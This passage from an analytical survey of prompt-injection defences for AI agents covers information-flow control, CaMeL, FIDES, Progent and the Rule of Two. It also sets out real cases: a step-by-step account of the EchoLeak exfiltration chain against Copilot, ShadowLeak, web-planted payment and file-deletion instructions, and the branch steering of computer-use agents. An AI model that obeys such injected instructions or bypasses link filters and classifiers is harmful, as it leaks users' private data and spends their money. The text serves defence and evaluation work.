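The action selector is the most secure design and the least capable. A customer-service bot of this type might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. It never reads the result of an action, so nothing in that result can redirect it.

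The map-reduce design tolerates some errors. In one example, an agent looks for this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but can't affect how any other file is handled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have done the same by sending an actual invoice. Whether an injection gains the attacker anything that an ordinary message wouldn't is a useful test for any design, because an injection that doesn't will do little harm.

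### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's tags come from information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built an agent called FIDES at Microsoft to study what this technique can guarantee and which tasks it rules out (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One says whether it is trusted, and anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists the people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both:

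$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

Two policies use these labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. A message may contain a piece of data only if everyone who will receive the message is permitted to read that data ($R \subseteq S$, where $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ is the set of permitted readers).

Applied naively, the first policy would prevent an assistant from making any payment after it read a single email, because its whole conversation would become untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

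That isolated model can be restricted to a short list of answers. A choice from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner take actions after seeing such an answer. For instance, the planner could receive a "yes" to whether an email contains a meeting request, without reading the email, and then add the meeting to the calendar.

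Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this last feature, which they found unnecessary for most of the tasks. An ordinary GPT-4o agent let through 152 injections, not counting cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES let through 21 with its policies switched off and none with them switched on. Hiding untrusted text therefore stopped most of the injections, and the policies stopped the rest.

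The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is the unweighted average across the four environments.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (chat) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

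The fall from 84% to 50% is large, and part of it came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. On the travel tasks, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a model better at reasoning. The rest of the fall came from the policies. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are designed to prevent.

The score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack arrived with a correct label. Anyone deploying a real system has to guess which fields an attacker can reach. As with SQLCHECK, the argument for the design is better evidence than the score. Costa and colleagues prove that the labels stop direct flows of secret data, but they acknowledge that an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

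### Privileges that fall

David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It resembles a 1977 model of computer security by Biba, in which a program that reads less trusted data loses the right to change more trusted data.

At the shop, an AI assistant reading a customer's email should be able to do only what the customer could do on the website. It could look up her orders and open a refund claim, but ordinary code or a member of staff would have to approve the claim. With these limits, she would gain nothing by hiding instructions in her email. The shop should also handle each customer's email in a separate session. Otherwise, a message from one customer could make the assistant reveal another's address.

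The rule is simple enough to apply without labels or an interpreter, but it restricts the agent more than CaMeL does on a task like Bob's. CaMeL's planner never reads the notes, so it keeps its privileges and can still send the document if the policy allows it.

The rest of David C's advice for the National Cyber Security Centre follows from his view that models are inherently confusable. He advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. The main protection should therefore be safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't rely on a language model. Security teams should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains whatever product they buy, and some uses may be too risky for a language model.

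He also recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly the model's full input and output and all its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works, and the early ones may appear in the logs as failed tool calls. External limits are therefore more valuable than their block rate alone would show, because each blocked action can warn the defender.

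Ordinary access control isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The shop's assistant, for example, uses the same genuine login to the payment system for a refund the shop owes and for one an attacker asked for.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

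*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a test for the many people who connect an agent to tools without designing a system around it. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

The outward channel can be hard to spot. An agent can put stolen data in the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison lists many products with this flaw, from ChatGPT to Slack, and says their makers usually fixed it by closing the outward channel. Nobody can do that for a user who combines tools from different suppliers. Even a single tool can provide everything an attack needs. One for GitHub could read public reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

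Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test from theft to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs to read untrusted content, access private data or internal systems, and act or communicate externally, a person should approve its actions. For example, Meta's travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before booking or paying. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms, but its browser starts without the user's saved logins. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. For example, it may lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

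These rules are coarse. The shop's assistant has every property on Meta's list, so a person would have to approve each refund, even routine ones that FIDES or a price cap could handle. The rules also depend on somebody classifying the input correctly. Meta suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trustworthy senders such as close friends, but a friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of her account. Meta says its rule reduces the severity of attacks and doesn't replace other precautions.

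### Attackers who adapt to the rules

Nasr and colleagues showed that defences inside or around the model perform much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that external enforcement had also been tested mostly against fixed attacks. They compared CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and several similar systems on paper, but attacked only Progent.

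Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the current task needs. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them as the agent reads more. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model with injections that presented the malicious action as a harmless step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would change the rules to allow the action.

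The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. It paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every injection goal, and was run three times. The attack success rate here is the share of those pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
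|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the test was mild. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The office tasks couldn't show whether Progent works, since no attack on them succeeded even without it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools on this approach, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

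*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test in the same month, with ten defences and five models. The attacker is a language model that writes an injection and tries to improve it over six rounds, based on how many times it worked. It isn't told which defence it faces, which makes it weaker than the attackers used by Nasr and colleagues.

On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack, reduced the success rate to 28.0%. External enforcement reduced it more, to 7.7% with Progent and 6.4% with DRIFT, which also restricts the agent to a plan. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

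DRIFT's 6.4% was more than double its rate under the fixed attack. DRIFT relies partly on a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and Ma and colleagues found their attack generally more effective against defences with a learned component like this. CaMeL and ROPE track where data came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help against them as long as their policies are correct. Four of the six researchers also built ROPE, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but it follows from how the systems work.

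Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how fully they specified the action. "Change my address" followed by the new address is fully specified, while "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the choice of action to whoever wrote the list. PIGuard failed 17.3% of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones, because an injection on a to-do list can look like any other item.

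Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT did so by permitting only tools that read data. This restriction protects the agent from a malicious to-do list, but it also prevents the agent from completing most of the legitimate items.

The guarantees that depend on ordinary code held in both studies. But neither study included an attacker who knew CaMeL's policies in detail and looked for a harmful action they allow, as a competent attacker would.

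### Lost tasks, policies and tired users

CaMeL's loss of 7 percentage points with o3 may be close to the best case. In Ma and colleagues' tests, which mostly used smaller models, CaMeL caused a larger drop in ordinary tasks completed than any other defence on four of the five models. Weak models struggle to write a complete program in advance, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

Better models won't help where the right plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six open-ended tasks from AgentDojo. The developers of a rival system selected this small sample, but one would expect a fixed plan to fail on such tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more realistic and open-ended tasks, found that nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks performed badly.

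Extra model calls take time and money. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because it used a model to write rules at the start and to review them after tool calls.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's cloud permissions, and he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such things. A missing rule can block legitimate work, and a rule that is too loose can let an attack through even if the interpreter works correctly.

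Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, try to catch some of these problems earlier. CaMeL checks each tool call only when it comes to it, so a plan may run for a long time before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and has a model checker, a program that tests such diagrams exhaustively, look for violations before anything runs. One of their rules says that an agent may cut a computer off from the network only with approval:

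$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolated} \Rightarrow \text{approved}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the program. The method can also express requirements about a whole task, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens, which a check on one tool call can't. It has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

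When a policy can't decide, these systems usually ask the user. People who see the same question fifty times a day stop reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat tired reviewers who approve unsafe actions as a separate risk, and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The shop's staff will decide more carefully if it asks them about five unusual refunds a day instead of every refund.

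### Screens and sensors

CaMeL's policies work because a tool such as "send email" has a clear meaning and named arguments. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen has tools such as "click at this point". The same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen at that point, so no policy on clicks can allow the safe ones and block the dangerous ones.

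*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planner never sees the screen, so it must write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. A separate vision model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

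Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to locate the cookie notice, and the vision model gave the location of the advertisement. Clicking on it took the agent to the attacker's website. The agent was still following its plan, which allowed a click on a cookie notice.

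Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that check the vision model's answer. One compared the answer with the web page's underlying code, and the other asked an independent vision model to check it against the screenshot. They then built attacks to show the limits of both. The fake notice exploited the first check, because an attacker who writes the advertisement also writes its code. For the second, they altered the advertisement's pixels so that the vision model gave a plausible explanation and location, and the screenshot, the code and the answer all appeared legitimate.

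Engineers use the same approach for physical sensors, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each misjudge an obstacle 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If an attacker designs one object to deceive both, their errors are no longer independent and the 1% estimate no longer holds. Adding a sensor therefore helps most when the attacker can't reach it, or can't affect it with the same object.

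A plausibility check compares a reading with something already known. If a car's camera reads a speed limit of 120 km/h on a street where the map says 30, the car should treat the reading as suspect. A projected image of a sign might also fail a check by the laser scanner, which would detect a flat wall. But a well-made metal sign in the wrong place would pass this second check, because both sensors would correctly detect a sign.

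When the checks disagree, the system needs an action that is safe under either reading. The car, for example, can keep to the lower speed limit. A safe action isn't always harmless, though, because an attacker who only wants to block a road can do so by making cars stop. The shop has a less harmful fallback. If it doubts a photograph, it can ask the customer to send the kettle back, which gives it evidence she can't fake by editing an image.

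### When the judgement is the product

Suppose the shop also runs a forum and uses a model to decide whether each post breaks the rules. The model has no tools or private data and can answer only "keep" or "remove". It reads each post separately, so one post can't influence the verdict on another. This design satisfies the Rule of Two and every principle above, but an attacker can still publish a banned post by getting the model to answer "keep" instead of "remove".

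In Costa and colleagues' example, restricting the model's output to one bit protected the calendar because an attacker needed many more bits to describe a theft. In content moderation, an attacker only needs to change one bit, the decision to allow or block a post. Models that sort job applications or look for tumours in scans have the same weakness. A designer can't forbid the harmful output because the same output is correct for other inputs.

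External limits can still reduce the damage from the model's wrong answers or correct them later. The forum can show a new member's posts to only a few people at first, let readers report what the model missed, and send uncertain cases to a moderator.

Moderation, however, has no easy equivalent of asking for the kettle back. Publishing a doubtful post gives the attacker what he wants, while holding it back delays honest members. If a site receives a million posts a day and sends 1% of them to moderators, they have 10,000 to read each day, and the site still publishes any banned post that the model confidently approves.

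## Observation of deployed systems and reported attacks

A shop choosing among these defences would want to know which attacks happen outside the laboratory. The evidence is patchy because companies seldom let outsiders examine their systems and most attackers keep their methods secret. For a 2020 study, Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and had unusually good access to both the software and the models.

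### Checks that were weaker than the models

Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods for keeping invalid inputs away from a model were less robust and more ad hoc than the model itself. Many of the systems had no clear definition of a valid input. Checks were unreliable even where the definition was clear, as in a voice-command system that should reject recordings. The researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of examples. The benchmark dataset for detecting spoofed recordings contained only 18,000 utterances, while one for transcription contained over 65,000. The transcription dataset covered only a limited vocabulary, so the real gap in available data was probably wider. The large image datasets didn't label a printed or projected object differently from a real one, so training on them didn't reward a model for telling the two apart.

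Many of the flaws were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose the kettle shop uses one model to check that a photograph shows a kettle and a second to look for cracks. If the first wrongly passes a picture of a cracked pavement, the second receives an image unlike anything in its training data, and its output could trigger a refund. Making each model somewhat more accurate doesn't fix this flaw, because the code still treats their outputs as correct.

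The team also judged that crude attacks were more likely than the small perturbations most researchers study, and just as hard to stop. The customer who sends a picture of somebody else's broken kettle doesn't need to adjust pixels. An attacker facing a camera usually can't adjust them, and has to put an object or a projection in front of it. When the team tested adversarial objects on video, the model's answers varied between frames in how close they came to the attacker's goal. A defender could treat this variation as a sign of an attack.

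Evtimov and colleagues don't name the systems or count the attacks of each kind, and they carried out most of the attacks they describe from experience themselves. Their ranking of likely attacks is therefore the judgement of well-placed experts, not a measurement.

### Phishing pages and gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) came closer to a measurement in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system for finding web pages built to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to review manually. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely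 at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that are decades old. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 such pages, so others can check the description.

This sample probably leaves out the most successful attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Sharma and Chen altered photographs so that a classifier put them in the wrong category with high confidence. If a phisher did the same with a web page, the detector would confidently label it harmless, and the company would have no particular reason to send it to an expert.

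Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings the contestants couldn't see. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. The effort an attack takes is usually measured by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend on it. The researchers reviewed the 88 papers on this kind of attack and defence that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

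Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, shows what a real attacker may have to get past. The early layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most effective in the last layers, which few events reach. The system also doesn't give its verdict immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change to a message helped. This would slow down the kind of trial and error that Nasr and colleagues used.

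The researchers' final answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their more general point, that attackers choose the easiest method that works, seems right. This is reassuring about small perturbations, which take expertise and computation, but not about prompt injection, where the easiest method is to write a plausible email.

### Guarding a model that is hard to change

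Engineers may be unable to replace a model quickly even when they know it has a weakness. Suppose the shop's model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the shop stores these lists to catch customers who send the same broken kettle twice. A new model gives different numbers for the same photograph, so the shop has to run both models until it has enough new records. Evtimov and colleagues saw such dependencies delay updates, and report that models with exploitable flaws often stayed in service for a long time.

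They recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences, which engineers can update as soon as they learn of a new attack. In their experience, this scaled and adapted better than retraining the model to resist attacks. But they acknowledge that a defence that is also a learned model has the same weaknesses, and Ball and colleagues proved that for some models no fast filter can be enough. The advice is therefore strongest when the defence is ordinary code that enforces a precise rule.

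Microsoft 365 Copilot had guards of both kinds. It answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and giving a language model whatever looks relevant. Only employees can question it, but the mail it searches can include messages from anyone.

### EchoLeak

When Greshake and colleagues redirected Bing Chat in 2023, the user had allowed it to read the attacker's page. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found an attack on Copilot that needed only an email, and called it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the company's own account. It works like this:

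1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that reads like office guidance for a human reader. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. The attacker has written a separate passage for each of many common topics, such as leave or the training of new staff, so Copilot's search is likely to pick one up.
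3. The model receives the passage together with the company's private data. It follows the attacker's instruction to choose the most sensitive item and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers. However, Markdown, the notation it uses for formatting, has several ways to write a link, and the filter misses some of them.
5. The address is presented as the location of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click.
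6. The browser loads images only from an approved list of sites. One of them, a Microsoft Teams service, will fetch other addresses on request, and it delivers the secret to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on Aim's account, reports that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

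The link filter failed because it read the same Markdown differently from the chat window, a flaw called a parser differential. The Teams service was a confused deputy, and Ravia describes the language model in similar terms, as a privileged program working for an unprivileged email. The classifier's failure is harder to trace to a particular mistake. Ravia notes that the email's instructions could easily seem meant for its human recipient, and that good datasets of real injections are scarce. Evtimov and colleagues had made almost the same complaint about spoofed recordings five years earlier.

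The only known EchoLeak attack was the researchers' own demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of somebody weaponising a prompt injection to steal concrete data from a production system. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or severely limited what data an attacker could take.

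### Patching code and retraining a classifier

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told her that five months was very slow. He attributed part of the delay to the time needed to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Separate guards evidently don't guarantee a quick repair, although this delay seems to have been partly organisational.

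A programmer can fix the link filter completely, because Markdown has a limited number of ways to write a link. The programmer can list them all and test that the filter removes each one. Making the filter use the chat window's own parser would be better still. An attacker then gains nothing by rewording the email, because the filter no longer depends on the wording. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing the overlooked kinds of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Its patches also reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations.

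A classifier has no equivalent repair. Microsoft could add the EchoLeak email to the training data, along with thousands of rewordings, and the retrained classifier would probably catch more attacks of this type. But nobody could list the rewordings that it would still miss. Suppose it catches all of 300 rewordings chosen at random. A classifier that misses 1% of them would pass this test about one time in twenty, because

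$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so even a perfect score only supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. An attacker doesn't choose rewordings at random and needs only one that works. Retraining may also change verdicts that were right before. For example, the new classifier might start blocking genuine emails from the compliance department, so its developers have to test its ordinary behaviour again as well.

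Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a technical problem that one solves and moves on from.

Hosted products have one advantage over traditional software. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers for every customer at once, while each website with an SQL injection flaw needs its own repair. But customers depend entirely on the vendor. Ravia believed no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack.

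Disclosure has had to adapt too. CVE, the public system for recording vulnerabilities, was built around software that customers install, where a record lists the versions they need to replace. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for EchoLeak, gives no version number and marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. In November 2026, some 18 months after the fix, the entry still displayed an automatic forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. Such a forecast makes more sense for installed software, which some customers forget to update.

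The entry also classifies EchoLeak as injection, which it defines as a failure to neutralise special elements. That definition fits the links, which contained special notation, but not the email, which contained instructions in ordinary English. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. They disagreed partly about whether the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component, whose boundary is hard to draw when an assistant can read everything its user can.

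In 2026 Microsoft issued another record, *CVE-2026-42824*, for a flaw that let an attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft says in the record that it has already fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that the record exists for transparency. Publishing this is better than not disclosing the flaw, but a one-sentence description doesn't give other developers examples to train and test against. Evtimov and colleagues had asked for a shared database with such examples for each failure. For EchoLeak, the useful detail came from Aim's own publication.

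### Injected instructions on the public web

Aim's researchers spent about three months analysing Copilot. Few criminals would put in that much effort if an ordinary phishing email worked as well. To find out what attacks other people attempt, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it belonged on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

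A simple phrase search returned mostly harmless pages, because research papers and blog posts about prompt injection quote the phrases attackers use. A filter that searched the shop's mailbox for those phrases would also flag a computer security newsletter that quoted them.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as a hidden request that an AI assistant change its tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add context to summaries of their pages, and others asked them to recommend their business over competitors. One site tried to keep AI systems away by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious injections included a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in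 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for either month, so this could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. It also doesn't say whether the figure is adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If injections were equally common in both snapshots, a change from 2 billion pages to 3 billion would raise the number found by about 50%. The rise is plausible, but two data points three months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

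Google's finding of little sophistication depends partly on its method. A search for well-known phrases would have missed the EchoLeak email, which avoided them. Google acknowledges that its method may miss unusual wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. The public web archive also contains no private email, the route EchoLeak used.

The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week of April 2026 and found somewhat more purposeful attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the transfer. Another asked for secret keys, and a third told agents to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the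 wild* (2026) compares the two searches. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Like Google, Forcepoint searched for stock phrases, so its results also over-represent crude attacks.

In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites trying to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered documentation for a Python software library and used hidden keywords to climb the search rankings. It asked human visitors to pay for a "developer key", and text positioned off the screen gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying the same supposed fee.

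Zscaler built a test agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and tried it with 26 language models. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four paid a malicious site: two of Meta's older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The share of real agents that would pay may differ from this 15%, because some models have far more users than others and a business can withhold the payment tool. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was fooled, since the site was also designed to cheat people.

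In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Such tools would let many attackers reuse the kind of work that took Aim three months on Copilot.

### Demonstrations without known victims

Researchers have continued to find ways into commercial agents. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test by the security company Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Manus recognised a plainly written injection in an email and warned the user. Salt Labs then disguised harmless code in an obscure notation. Manus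 decoded the code, ran it on its server and warned the user only afterwards. Malicious code could have sent the user's files away before the warning appeared. The developer has since fixed this.

Demonstrations like these are good evidence that an attack is possible, but they are little help in estimating how common such attacks are. Researchers tend to choose famous products and publish their successes, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the published cases. Many of them also work for companies that sell protection. Aim, for example, used its account of EchoLeak to promote guardrails it had developed against this type of attack. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw, so there is no reason to doubt that EchoLeak worked, but this commercial interest is a reason to treat predictions about the wider danger with some caution.

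None of the cases above has a confirmed victim. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. According to the GCVE entry, the US agency CISA judged three days after the public disclosure that there was no known exploitation. Microsoft was in a good position to investigate because the final request passed through its Teams service. However, its statement doesn't explain how it checked, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting that nobody was harmed.

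Victims may have little chance of noticing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the tool to find private information in the inbox and visit a web address that included that information. The request came from the service's computers, so it might not appear in the victim's browser or in the records of their company's security software. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was again no public evidence of victims.

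Theft from a database can also go unnoticed, but the stolen records often turn up for sale, and investigators can then trace them to the source. A single secret taken from one employee's inbox may never surface. An agent's owner could find a fraudulent payment on a statement, but Zscaler suspects the sites it found requested only one to five dollars partly so that nobody would check their statement.
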